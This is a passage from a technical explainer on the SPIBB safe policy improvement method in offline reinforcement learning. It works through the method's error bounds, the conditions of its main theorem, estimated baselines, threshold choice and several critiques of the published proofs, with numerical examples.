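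| Observations N | Error limit ε | Average L1 error of a move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.06 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.31 |
| 13 | 1.96 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The L1 error can never exceed 2, so the limit on the transitions rules nothing out with 12 or fewer observations. With 13, it excludes only the most extreme errors. With 20, it still allows an error of 1.58, about 16 times the error of 0.10 in the worked example.

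With 10 or more observations, the limit is about seven times the average error. Part of this gap arises because ε has to hold with 90% confidence for all 100 pairs at once, whatever the true probabilities are. For an action that leads to all 25 states with equal probability, the limit is only about 1.8 times the average error. Most of the gap in the grid therefore arises because the limit is calculated without using the fact that each move has so few possible outcomes.

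Requiring more confidence raises ε only slightly. At 100 observations, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises ε from 0.71 to 0.77, but halving ε takes four times as many observations. The number of observations needed to bring ε below 2 is half the logarithm, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, it is 353 per state-action pair instead of 13.

Knowledge about the process can reduce these numbers considerably. Petrik and colleagues tested their methods on a battery that buys and sells energy. The physics of charging is well understood, so they only had to estimate the probabilities of moves between 10 price levels, instead of the transition probabilities for 1,000 state-action pairs. The price also moves independently of what the battery does, so every observed price change provides data about all the actions at that price level.

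### The guarantee that needs every pair

The error limit leads directly to a guarantee for Basic RL, which optimises M̂ without any restriction. SPIBB generalises this result. Its source is Theorem 8 of the 2016 paper by Petrik and colleagues, the bound on Basic RL's loss from the first section:

ρ(π*, M*) − ρ(π_Basic, M*) ≤ 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest e(x, a) over all pairs)

Here π* is the best policy in the true MDP, and e(x, a) is the error limit for a pair. The factor 2 arises because the value estimated with M̂ may be too high for the policy that Basic RL chooses and too low for π*.

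Theorem 8 itself contains no count. The requirement on the counts appears in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, which describes it as a direct consequence. The calculation takes two steps. Write L for the logarithm log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ), and V_max for R_max/(1 − γ), the largest return that rewards of this size allow. If every pair has at least N observations, the largest e(x, a) is at most √(2L/N), and the loss is at most

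(2γV_max / (1 − γ)) × √(2L/N)

For this to be no more than ζ, N has to be at least 8γ²V_max²L / (ζ²(1 − γ)²). The published requirement omits γ²:

N_D(x, a) ≥ 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) for every pair (x, a)

Leaving out γ² makes the requirement about 11% stricter when γ = 0.95, just enough to also cover reward errors, which Theorem 8 doesn't include. For one policy, transition errors change the performance by at most γεV_max/(1 − γ), and reward errors by at most εR_max/(1 − γ), which equals εV_max if V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). The two bounds then add up to εV_max/(1 − γ), which is the transition bound without its factor of γ. The SPIBB paper also allows a smaller V_max if the user knows one, but then the stricter requirement doesn't fully cover the reward errors.

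If the counts meet the requirement, Basic RL's policy is within ζ of the best possible policy with probability at least 1 − δ. It is then also at most ζ worse than the baseline, since no baseline is better than the best policy. This guarantee is stronger than safe improvement, but it requires a lot of data. If the user accepts a loss of a tenth of V_max and γ = 0.95, the grid needs about 8 million observations of every state-action pair.

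The larger obstacle is that every pair must be observed this often. In the workshop paper's map of the grid, some pairs occurred about once in a million trajectories, so collecting 8 million observations of such a pair would take about 8 trillion trajectories. If the baseline never takes some action, no amount of data collected with it can meet the requirement.

The guarantee also stays weak if even one pair has few observations. Suppose 99 of the grid's pairs have 10 million observations each and the last one has a single observation. The largest e(x, a) is then 2, the same as if the dataset were almost empty. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* reports that the largest e(x, a) would have been 2 in all of its experiments, because even big datasets contained pairs that the baseline had tried only once or twice.

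A bound based on the average error would be less fragile, and Petrik and colleagues prove one for their robust methods. It weights each error by how often the optimal policy and the baseline visit the state where it occurs, so errors in states that neither policy visits don't affect the bound. Their bound for Basic RL has to use the largest error instead, because Basic RL chooses its policy by maximising over M̂. If an error in M̂ makes an action look better than it is, the chosen policy can end up visiting the state with that error often, even if the baseline rarely did.

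### From a property of the data to a chosen threshold

In the requirement above, N is the smallest count in the dataset. The user can look it up but can't change it without collecting more data. SPIBB replaces it with the threshold N∧, which the user chooses. Pairs with fewer observations go into 𝔅 and keep their baseline probabilities, and only the remaining pairs have to meet the error limit. These all have at least N∧ observations, so their errors are at most

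ε = √( (2/N∧) × log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) )

For the dataset with 99 well-known pairs and one rare pair, a threshold of 1,000 gives ε = 0.22, and a threshold of 10 million gives 0.002. In both cases the rare pair is the only one in 𝔅, and its error doesn't affect ε, however large it is. SPIBB's performance guarantee includes an allowance for estimation errors that is proportional to ε, so this allowance shrinks as the threshold rises.

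On most datasets, choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. Raising it from 20 to 1,000 reduces ε from 1.58 to 0.22 in the grid, but it also moves every pair with 20 to 999 observations into 𝔅, where the policy can no longer improve on the baseline. With a threshold of 12 or less, the algorithm still runs, but ε is above 2 and no longer effectively limits the errors in the free pairs' transition probabilities.

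The number of pairs in the logarithm is still 100, even when most of them are in 𝔅. The data determine which pairs are in 𝔅, so none can be left out of the union bound before the data are seen.

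## What exactly does the theorem promise, and on what conditions?

Theorem 2 of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* turns the limit on estimation errors into a limit on lost performance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π_spibb that Π_b-SPIBB returns satisfies

ρ(π_spibb, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ

where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − ρ(π_spibb, M̂) + ρ(π_b, M̂)

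The square root is the error limit ε for pairs with at least N∧ observations. The whole first term, 4εV_max/(1 − γ), is an allowance for estimation errors. The other two terms subtract the estimated gain, which is how much better the new policy is than the baseline in M̂. In words, the theorem is

true gain ≥ estimated gain − error allowance

Suppose the allowance is 30 points, and in M̂ the new policy scores 62 and the baseline scores 50. Then ζ = 30 − (62 − 50) = 18, so the new policy is at most 18 points worse than the baseline in the true MDP. If the new policy scored 85 in M̂, ζ would be 30 − (85 − 50) = −5, and the new policy would be at least 5 points better than the baseline in the true MDP.

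### Reading the formula

By Theorem 1, the estimated gain is never negative, so ζ is at most the error allowance. The user can calculate this allowance before training, but the exact ζ is available only afterward because it depends on the policy the algorithm finds. Scholl and colleagues restate the guarantee using only the error allowance.

In the safety criterion, by contrast, the user chooses ζ as a tolerance, which *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a slack parameter. The theorem certifies a real improvement only when ζ is negative.

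A cautious user can deploy the new policy only if ζ is negative and otherwise keep the baseline. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deployed policy is then no worse than the baseline. The published algorithm doesn't include this test and returns its policy whatever ζ is. The test's drawback is that it rejects every improvement smaller than the error allowance.

The allowance is proportional to V_max, so a tighter value makes it smaller. In the running example the largest reward is 100, and the general formula R_max/(1 − γ) gives a V_max of 2,000. But the episode ends at the goal, so the agent collects the 100 points at most once, and an agent that bumps into walls forever loses 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200 points. A user who knows this can set V_max to 200, which cuts the allowance to a tenth.

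The factor 1/(1 − γ) is often read as a horizon, the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead. It is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. For a fixed V_max, the allowance grows in proportion to the horizon, so going from γ = 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 5. But V_max can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), as *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) points out. In that case the allowance grows with the square of the horizon, and the same change in γ multiplies it by 25.

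The allowance ζ doesn't depend on how much the new policy differs from the baseline. If Π_b-SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged, the true loss is zero, but the formula still gives ζ = 30 in the example above.

The last line of the proof in the paper's appendix omits the 2 in front of |X||A|, although the theorem includes it. Simão (2023) also omits the 2 in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but he assumes that the rewards are known, and in that case the error limit by Petrik and colleagues doesn't need it.

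### What does the probability refer to?

The SPIBB paper describes 1 − δ in two ways that support different claims. Its percentile criterion treats the dataset as given and the MDP as uncertain, so 1 − δ is a Bayesian probability, and the paper also calls its bounds Bayesian. However, its proof relies on the inequalities from the previous section, where the true MDP is fixed and the dataset is random, so 1 − δ is a frequentist probability there. Simão and colleagues accordingly write the criterion with M* fixed, and Scholl and colleagues add a subscript D to the probability in their own safety theorem to stress that the dataset is random.

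The proof supports the frequentist claim. Suppose 1,000 hospitals with identical patients each collect their own dataset with the same baseline and run Π_b-SPIBB with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them get a policy that falls below the baseline by more than their ζ. This holds for any true MDP, and nobody has to specify in advance which MDPs are plausible.

Even if a method fails only 5% of the time, a hospital can't look at its own dataset and conclude that its new policy is safe with probability 95%. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use such a method, and for 900 of them the baseline is already the best possible policy. The method recommends a worse policy to 5% of these, which is 45 hospitals, and leaves the other 855 with their baseline. It finds a real improvement for each of the 100 hospitals whose baseline could be improved. No hospital had more than a 5% chance of a bad result beforehand,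 but 45 of the 145 that receive a new policy, or 31%, get a worse one.

This percentage depends on how many baselines were already optimal. A Bayesian analysis would express that as a prior, which assigns each MDP a probability before anyone sees the data. Theorem 2 has no prior, so it can't give the probability for a particular dataset.

The frequentist guarantee still implies that, for any prior, the probability of failure given the data is at most δ when averaged over the datasets that could occur. With δ = 0.01, for example, there is at most a 10% chance of drawing a dataset for which that probability is 10% or more. Making the claim for one particular dataset requires choosing a prior and deriving the error limits from it. DUIPI, which lowers the values of uncertain actions, starts from a prior for the transition probabilities. But it also assumes that the action values follow a normal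 distribution, and its stated confidence is only as reliable as these assumptions.

### The conditions

Theorem 2 holds under these conditions:

- The process has finitely many states and actions.
- The recorded state contains everything that affects the next state and the reward (full observability).
- The transition probabilities and rewards stay the same during data collection and deployment.
- The user knows a valid upper bound V_max.
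- The user knows the baseline's probability for every action.
- The baseline collected the data.
- The user chose N∧ and δ before seeing the data.

The theorem holds whatever the quality of the baseline, which can come from a simulator or an expert's rules of thumb. It also holds when the data don't cover the whole process.

Full observability is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose doctors give treatment A to mild cases and B to severe ones, in equal numbers, but the record omits severity. A cures 90% of the mild cases and B cures 60% of the severe ones, so the doctors cure 75% of all patients. In the record, all patients are in the same state, and A looks better than B by 90% to 60%. Since the counts are high, Π_b-SPIBB gives everyone A. If A cures only 40% of severe cases, the new policy cures 65% of all patients, 10 points fewer than the doctors did, although its estimated gain was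 15 points. More data would not help, because the estimates would converge to the same misleading values.

*Deep SPI* (2025) notes that standard methods for safe policy improvement assume that the model's states are those of the true process. They therefore don't cover systems in which a neural network first learns a summary of the observations, since that summary may leave out something that matters.

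Changes over time cause a similar problem. If a hospital's patients are older now than when it collected its data, M̂ approaches the old process as the dataset grows, and the theorem compares the two policies in that process rather than the current one.

Simão describes a case where the conditions on the baseline were hard to meet. Kosiorek tested SPIBB in a simulated steel plant, where a hand-written rule decided when to launch each ladle, a container of metal that moves through a series of treatment stations. SPIBB steadily improved on the rule, increasing production and reducing idle time. But the rule depended on the time since the last launch, so the state had to include this time as well, which can greatly increase the number of states. The rule also covered only the states that normally occur, so the algorithm had no baseline to copy in any other state.

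The SPIBB paper says requiring the baseline to have collected the data is a limiting factor, and it also tests the algorithms on data from a random policy.

### If the baseline is unknown

In many applications the record shows what people did, but nobody can write down the probabilities behind their decisions. Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from the same dataset:

π̂_b(a|x) = N_D(x, a) / N_D(x)

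where N_D(x) is the number of visits to state x. If the dataset contains 60 visits to a square and the baseline went right on 35 of them, the estimate for right is 35/60, or about 0.58. In states without visits, every action gets the same probability.

If the algorithm uses this estimate in place of the true baseline, its policy is at most ζ̂ worse than the true baseline with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′, where

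ζ̂ = ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

Here, N is the number of trajectories in the dataset, and the user chooses δ′. For example, if δ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.025, the overall confidence is 90%.

The added term limits the difference in performance between the estimated and the true baseline. A policy's performance depends on how often it visits each state-action pair, so the proof compares how often the two baselines visit each pair. It uses an inequality of the same form as the one by Weissman and colleagues, but with the |X||A| pairs in place of the |X| successor states, and trajectories in place of observations. The failure probability is then at most 2^(|X||A|) exp(−Nε²/2). Setting this equal to δ′ and solving for ε gives the square root above, after rounding 4 log 2 ≈ 2.77 up to 3. The factor of 2 in front arises because the proof bounds two distances, one between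 the true baseline's visits and the visits recorded in the dataset, and one between the recorded visits and the estimated baseline's visits.

Raising N∧ shrinks the error allowance in ζ but not the added term. Simão and colleagues explain that no setting could remove this term, because otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

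Only more trajectories reduce the added term, not longer ones. Later states in a trajectory depend on earlier events, so even a million transitions from three trajectories can still misrepresent the baseline. In the grid, with δ′ = 0.025 and 10,000 trajectories, the added term is about 500 points, more than the whole range of possible returns. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 100 million trajectories.

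Two steps of the proof are also less rigorous than the rest. The first applies the original guarantee with π̂_b as the baseline, on the grounds that π̂_b was more likely to produce the dataset than the true baseline was. But the original guarantee is for a baseline that doesn't depend on the data, and π̂_b does. The second treats π̂_b as independent of the recorded visits, on the grounds that the actual dependence can only bring the two closer together. That is plausible, but the paper gives no inequality to support it.

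In experiments, estimating the baseline reduced performance much less than the added term would allow. On random MDPs with 50 states and a nearly optimal baseline, Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that this is because random errors in the estimate improve the new policy when they favour good actions, while the algorithm tends to avoid states where they favour bad ones. On small datasets, though, the worst runs were worse with the estimated baseline. The 1% quantile, the level that 99% of runs exceed, was close to that of the estimated baseline itself. With around 100 trajectories, it was close to the result with the true baseline.

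The second experiment used SPIBB-DQN to steer a simulated helicopter towards the far corner of an area. The theorem doesn't apply here because the positions and speeds are continuous. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average. The table compares SPIBB using the true baseline with SPIBB using each of two estimates of it, over 1,000 datasets of each size.

| Baseline used by SPIBB | Runs better than the true baseline (3,000 transitions) | Mean score (3,000 transitions) | Runs better than the true baseline (10,000 transitions) | Mean score (10,000 transitions) |
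|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| Neural-network estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Pseudo-count estimate | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |

With 3,000 transitions, SPIBB with an estimated baseline beat the true baseline only slightly more than half the time. With 10,000, it usually did, even though both estimates were clearly worse than the true baseline when used as policies, with mean scores of 1.88 and 1.26.

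### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

Theorem 2 applies to one threshold that the user fixes in advance. If the user instead trains with several thresholds and keeps the policy with the lowest ζ, each policy still has its own guarantee, but the selection favours thresholds for which M̂ overestimates the gain. With ten thresholds and δ = 0.05 for each, the selected policy's bound could be false up to 50% of the time.

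Dividing δ by the number of candidates, K, fixes this. If each of ten thresholds gets δ = 0.005, then by the union bound all ten guarantees hold together with probability at least 95%, so the user may pick any of the ten policies. The division adds log K to the logarithm in ε. For ten candidates in the grid, it adds 2.3 to about 25, which makes the error allowance about 4.5% larger.

K has to include every threshold the user might have tried, even if the search stopped early. Someone who starts with 100 and then goes up or down depending on the result has at least three candidates, although they train with only two.

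The same issue arises when the user wants the smallest threshold that achieves a given ζ. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives a bound on the threshold needed for fixed ζ and δ, but the bound depends on the difference in estimated performance between the baseline and the trained policy. The user learns this difference only by training with some threshold first. To avoid this circularity, they can assume an estimated gain of zero, which gives a threshold that is higher but doesn't depend on the data.

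Published experiments often choose N∧ in a way that a real user can't. Scholl and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best-performing ones, 10 on one benchmark and 7 on another. They could measure performance because they knew the true MDP. They say they ignored the safety guarantees in this search. At both thresholds, ε is above 2 at any confidence level.

### Repeated rounds of improvement

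A company might deploy the new policy, collect data with it, and run Π_b-SPIBB again with that policy as the baseline. Each round then has a guarantee relative to the previous policy, not to the original one. If round k has a loss limit of ζ_k, the policy after T rounds satisfies

ρ(π_T, M*) ≥ ρ(π_0, M*) − (ζ_1 + ζ_2 + … + ζ_T)

with probability at least 1 − Tδ. With ten rounds, ζ = 2 in each and δ = 0.05, the final policy may be 20 points worse than the original baseline, and the confidence has dropped to 50%. As each round uses fresh data, one can multiply the probabilities instead, but 0.95¹⁰ is still only about 60%.

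The user can easily keep the original confidence by dividing δ by the number of rounds. If they don't know the number in advance, they can use δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the next and so on, which never adds up to more than δ.

To keep the total loss within 2 points over ten rounds, we can allow a loss of only 0.2 points per round. If we ignore the estimated gains, this requires a threshold about 100 times as high, because the error allowance shrinks as 1/√N∧. Each round also needs its own data, because the earlier data came from a different policy. Deploying only when ζ is negative avoids the need for the higher threshold, since every accepted round then has a certified gain and only the failure probabilities add up.

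Simão and colleagues leave repeated updates to future work, and Simão's thesis presents the method as meant for situations where updates are rare and each is a firm commitment. The algorithm can also change the policy only a limited number of times. In the earlier four-action example, one round reduces the probability of a₂ to zero. Like any action the baseline never takes, a₂ then stays at zero in every later round, even if it is the best action. Each change to the policy in a state eliminates at least one action this way, so with four actions, the policy in that state can change at most three times.

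## Why does the bound hold?

Π_b-SPIBB takes rare actions as often as the baseline does, even though M̂'s estimates of where they lead can be badly wrong and the error limit ε doesn't cover them. The bound can still hold because the baseline collected the data, so the dataset shows how often rare actions follow each free action and what usually happens afterward.

Suppose the baseline took action a in state x₀ 1,000 times and always reached state x₁. There it chooses b with probability 0.99 and c with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains 990 uses of b and 10 of c. With N∧ = 100, only c is bootstrapped. Both b and c end the episode. Action b always gives a reward of 10, while c gives 100 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 50. By luck, c gave 100 in eight of its ten uses, so its estimated value in M̂ is 80.

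That 30-point error changes the value of x₁ by only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, because every policy in Π_b takes c there once in a hundred visits. The new policy may choose a more often than the baseline, and then it also takes c more often, but the error per use of a is still 0.3.

Ten outcomes are too few to estimate c accurately. But the dataset also holds 1,000 outcomes of a longer course of action, which is to take a and then follow the baseline through any rare actions until it next takes a free one. This course stops at x₁ in 990 cases, where the baseline takes b next, and runs through c to the end of the episode in the other ten. The proof in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* treats each such course as a single action with its own count, so it doesn't require a separate accurate estimate of c.

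### Turning rare actions into options

The proof first splits the baseline into two parts. The free part, π̇_b, keeps the probabilities of the free actions and sets the others to zero. The bootstrapped part, π̃_b, does the reverse. In the earlier four-action state, the free part gives 0.4 to a₂ and 0.3 to a₃, and the bootstrapped part gives 0.1 to a₁ and 0.2 to a₄. The probabilities in the free part sum to β(x) in state x, which is 0.7 here.

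The longer courses of action are options, a concept that Sutton, Precup and Singh developed in 1999. An option can last several steps. It has a set of states where it can start, a rule for acting while it runs, and a probability of ending in each state it reaches. For every action a, the proof defines an option o_a:

- It can start in any state x where the pair (x, a) is free.
- Its first step is a, and any further steps follow the bootstrapped part of the baseline.
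- When it reaches a state x, it ends there with probability β(x).

If o_a reaches the four-action state, it ends with probability 0.7, takes a₁ with probability 0.1, or takes a₄ with probability 0.2. If it takes an action, it continues from the next state. When it ends, the policy chooses the next option. In a state where every action is bootstrapped, β is 0, so no option ends there and the policy makes no choice.

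Replacing the actions with these options turns the MDP into a semi-MDP, a decision process in which one decision can take up several time steps. Two quantities describe each option. R(x, o) is the expected discounted reward while the option runs, and T combines where it ends with how long it takes:

T(x′|x, o) = Σ_k γ^k × P(o ends in x′ after k steps)

In the example, with γ = 0.95, the option o_a ends in x₁ after one step with probability 0.99, so T(x₁|x₀, o_a) = 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94. The expected reward of o_a is 0.95 × 0.01 × 50 ≈ 0.48, all of it from c. Every option lasts at least one step, so for each option the values of T sum to at most γ.

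A policy in the semi-MDP assigns each available option a probability μ(o_a|x). It corresponds to a policy in the original process through

π(a|x) = β(x) × μ(o_a|x) for every free action a

with the baseline's probabilities for all the other actions. In the four-action state, choosing the option for a₃ with certainty means taking a₃ with probability 0.7, as Π_b-SPIBB does. The baseline itself chooses the options for a₂ and a₃ with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7.

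Every choice of μ gives a policy in Π_b, and every policy in Π_b arises from some μ. Searching Π_b in the original process is therefore the same as searching all policies in the semi-MDP, with no constraint. Performance is also the same, because both descriptions produce the same trajectories. This equivalence holds only if the policy takes each rare action exactly as often as the baseline does. Otherwise o_a no longer describes what follows a, so the proof does not carry over to Π_≤b-SPIBB.

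### From estimation errors to value errors

The semi-MDP contains only options that start with a free pair, and each of these pairs has at least N∧ observations. Proposition 1 therefore gives two limits that hold for all these options at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For each option, the estimated and true values of T differ by at most ε in total, and the estimated and true rewards differ by at most ε times the largest option reward.

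The proposition rests on a result by Petrik and colleagues for ordinary one-step transitions. The outcome of an option also includes a duration, but this doesn't make the bound any worse. The total difference in T is the largest sum obtainable by giving each state's difference a plus or minus sign, and there are 2^|X| ways to choose the signs. For each choice, every recorded run of the option contributes either γ^k or −γ^k, which lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the same exponential as for ordinary transitions.

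Lemma 1 turns these limits into a limit on the option values. Take two semi-MDPs, one true and one estimated, and follow the same policy in both. The value of starting option o in state x is

Q₁(x, o) = R₁(x, o) + Σ_x′ T₁(x′|x, o) V₁(x′)

in the first, and the same with 2 in place of 1 in the second. V(x′) is the value of x′ at the moment when the policy chooses its next option there. Subtract the second equation from the first, then add and subtract Σ T₁V₂:

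Q₁ − Q₂ = (R₁ − R₂) + Σ_x′ (T₁ − T₂) V₂(x′) + Σ_x′ T₁ (V₁(x′) − V₂(x′))

Let D be the largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂ for any state and option. The three terms have these limits:

- The rewards differ by at most ε times the largest option reward. An option's reward is at most V_max, so this term is at most εV_max.
- The values of T differ by at most ε in total, and no state is worth more than V_max in absolute value, so the second term is also at most εV_max.
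- The values of T₁ add up to at most γ, and V₁ and V₂ are averages of Q₁ and Q₂ with the same weights, so the third term is at most γD.

Together they give D ≤ 2εV_max + γD, and therefore

D ≤ 2εV_max / (1 − γ)

The first two terms are the new error that each decision adds. The third carries over errors from later decisions, which count for less because of the discount. The paper's version inverts a matrix instead of using D, with the same result. Petrik and colleagues had already used the step of adding and subtracting a mixed term in a lemma for ordinary MDPs.

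### Where the 4 comes from

The performance of a policy is its value at the start of an episode. So if Proposition 1 holds, every policy π in Π_b satisfies

|ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π, M̂)| ≤ 2εV_max / (1 − γ)

Theorem 2 compares the new policy with the baseline, and the estimated values of both can be wrong. In the worst case, M̂ overestimates the new policy's value and underestimates the baseline's, each by the maximum error of 2εV_max/(1 − γ). The two errors add up to 4εV_max/(1 − γ), the error allowance in the theorem.

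In the earlier example with an allowance of 30 points, each estimate could be off by up to 15. The new policy's true performance is then at least 62 − 15 = 47 and the baseline's is at most 50 + 15 = 65, so the loss is at most 65 − 47 = 18 points.

Lemma 2 gives this comparison for every policy in Π_b, and Theorem 2 is the special case where that policy is the baseline. Because the lemma covers all of Π_b, and no policy in Π_b outperforms the new one in M̂, none can outperform it in the true MDP by more than the error allowance. If this allowance is small, the new policy is close to the best in Π_b.

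The bound holds even though the same data are used both to choose the policy and to establish its guarantee. The limits in Proposition 1 apply to the model and don't depend on the policy. When they hold, Lemma 1 applies to every policy in Π_b at once, including the one the search picks. If each policy had only its own 95% guarantee, a search through many of them would tend to select one whose guarantee fails.

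This protection has a price, which is the factor 2^|X| in the logarithm. The values of the next states depend on the policy, so the error limit has to work for any values they might have. If the policy were fixed in advance, its values in the true MDP would be fixed too, and 2^|X| could drop out. *Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* uses a limit of this kind for the baseline's own action values:

√( (2/N) × log( 2|X||A| / δ ) )

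For the grid with 100 observations and δ = 0.1, this is 0.39 instead of 0.71.

### Is the factor of 2 in Lemma 1 necessary?

The lemma's limit is 2εV_max/(1 − γ), but Laroche and colleagues suspect that half of that, εV_max/(1 − γ), would be enough. They note that this remains to be proven. The smaller limit holds in an ordinary MDP with V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), as shown earlier. With options, the reward can be nearly as large as V_max and the second term has no factor of γ, so the proof has to count both terms in full.

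One can prove the bound by bounding an option's reward and the value of its final state together, though this argument is not in the paper. Suppose a recorded run of an option lasted k steps. The discounted reward it collected is at most (1 − γ^k)V_max, and γ^k times the value of the state where it ended is at most γ^k V_max, so their sum never exceeds V_max. A longer run can collect more reward, but the value of its final state is discounted more.

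The average of these sums is a sample mean, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error. The values of the final states depend on the policy, but the error is largest when each of them is either V_max or −V_max, which leaves 2^|X| cases. A union bound over these cases, all state-action pairs and both directions of error gives an error bound of εV_max, with the same ε as in the theorem.

The error allowance then falls from 4εV_max/(1 − γ) to 2εV_max/(1 − γ), so a quarter of the threshold N∧ is enough for the same allowance. However, the argument requires V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). For the grid, a user could set V_max to 200 instead of 2,000, but the argument doesn't rule out a run that collects the 100 points at the goal and ends in a state worth 200, which would give a sum of almost 300. The argument also relies on the assumptions of Proposition 1.

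### Why the baseline must have collected the data

A footnote in the paper's proof requires that π_b generated the trajectories, "so that the options are consistent with the dataset." Without this condition, the theorem can fail no matter how much data there is.

Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the baseline takes action a in x₀ with probability 0.1 and d with probability 0.9. Action d gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Action a leads to x₁, where the baseline takes b with probability 0.7 and c with probability 0.3. Both end the episode, but b gives a reward of 10 and c gives −100. The data were collected by a policy other than the baseline, and that policy never took c.

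Because c has no observations, it is bootstrapped, and the published code gives it a value of 0 by default. In M̂, x₁ is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and action a is worth 6.3, more than the 5 points from d, so Π_b-SPIBB always takes a. In reality, x₁ is worth 7 − 30 = −23 and a is worth −20.7, which makes the new policy about 23 points worse than the baseline, whose performance is 2.43.

Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help. The counts of a, b and d can grow without limit, and so can the threshold, until the error allowance is close to zero. The guaranteed improvement under the formula in Theorem 2 is then almost the full estimated gain of 1.2 points.

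This would be very unlikely if the baseline had collected the data, because a dataset with 1,000 uses of a would also contain about 300 uses of c. If N∧ is 100, c is then a free action with plenty of observations. If N∧ is 500, c is bootstrapped, but the recorded runs of o_a include c's losses in roughly the right proportion. In both cases, a would look like a bad choice in M̂.

Two later papers include the condition in the problem definition. *More for Less* defines the dataset as a set of paths under the baseline, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes it as historical data from executing the baseline.

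### Does the proof use the right estimate?

There are two ways to estimate the semi-MDP, and the proof switches from one to the other without comment. One way is to average the outcomes of each option's recorded runs. Proposition 1, which concerns a semi-MDP "estimated from a dataset", uses this estimate. The other is to compute what each option would do in M̂. The proof of Lemma 2 needs this second estimate, because the algorithm optimises in M̂ and the theorem contains the estimated gain in M̂.

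The direct estimate and the one from M̂ can differ. Suppose the baseline took a 100 times and reached x₁ on 60 of them, and also reached x₁ 30 times from elsewhere. Its only action at x₁ is c, so c has 90 observations there and is bootstrapped if N∧ = 100. Action c led to a state y in 45 of the 60 visits that followed a and in 15 of the other 30. Of the 100 recorded runs of o_a, 45 passed through x₁ to y, so the direct estimate of that route's probability is 0.45. M̂ pools all 90 uses of c, so its estimate is the 0.60 probability of reaching x₁ times 60/90, or 0.40.

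If the agent could reach x₁ only through a, the two would agree, since 60/100 × 45/60 = 45/100. They would differ again if the baseline had several rare actions in x₁, because M̂'s version uses the known probabilities of these actions, while the recorded runs reflect how often they were actually taken.

M̂'s version uses more information, so it is plausibly at least as accurate in most cases, but this needs its own proof. The obvious approach, adding up limits on M̂'s error for each rare pair along the option, only works in some cases. It works well in the opening example, where the L1 error for c can't exceed 2 and the option takes c 1% of the time, so c contributes at most 0.02. But if an option passes through 20 rare pairs in a row, each with slightly fewer than N∧ observations, the limits add up to more than 20ε, while the direct estimate of the whole run has a single limit of ε. In practice,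 the errors partly cancel out, but a sum of worst cases doesn't account for this.

*More for Less* deals with a similar problem in a different construction. It splits every action with more than two possible outcomes into a series of two-way steps, and it transforms the dataset along with the process. If an action led to three states 50, 30 and 20 times, the first step separates the first state's 50 observations from the other 50, and the second step splits those into 30 and 20. The computed estimate for the second state is 50/100 × 30/50 = 0.30, which matches the direct estimate of 30/100 from the original data because every observation of the second step comes from the first. With bootstrapped options, however, a rare pair can have observations from many different places.

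Scholl and colleagues raise a closely related doubt about the proof in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. That proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the baseline's action values, with N_D(x, a) as the number of observations. But it computes these values in M̂, where the value of a pair depends on estimates for many other pairs. Scholl and colleagues write that the inequality applies to sums of random variables and that they don't know how to apply it to such a value. Their proof replaces the value computed in M̂ with the average of the returns that the baseline received after taking the action. This is the same change as replacing the semi-MDP computed in M̂ with the one estimated from recorded runs.

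They do not raise this doubt about Π_b-SPIBB, which they describe as provably safe. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* also restates the bound unchanged.

Scholl and colleagues also found an error in the theory of the soft version. One of its theorems assumes that the uncertainty about the next state-action pair is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one. Suppose an action leads to one of n final states with equal probability, and nothing else leads to them. Each final state then has about 1/n of the action's observations, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. Two final states are therefore enough to violate the assumption for any γ above 0.71. On randomly generated MDPs, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it for every pair once γ was above 0.6. Π_b-SPIBB doesn't need this assumption, because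 a successor with too few observations becomes part of the option that leads to it.

### Are the recorded runs independent?

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, but all the runs in a trajectory come from the same walk through the process. The runs never overlap, because every free action ends the previous run and starts a new one. Each recorded transition after the first free action therefore belongs to exactly one run. By the Markov property, what happens in a run depends only on the state and action it starts with.

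The returns that Scholl and colleagues average don't have this advantage. Each return includes the rewards up to the end of the trajectory, so if the baseline takes an action at steps 1 and 5, the rewards after step 5 count in both returns. Their theorem therefore has to assume that the returns are independent.

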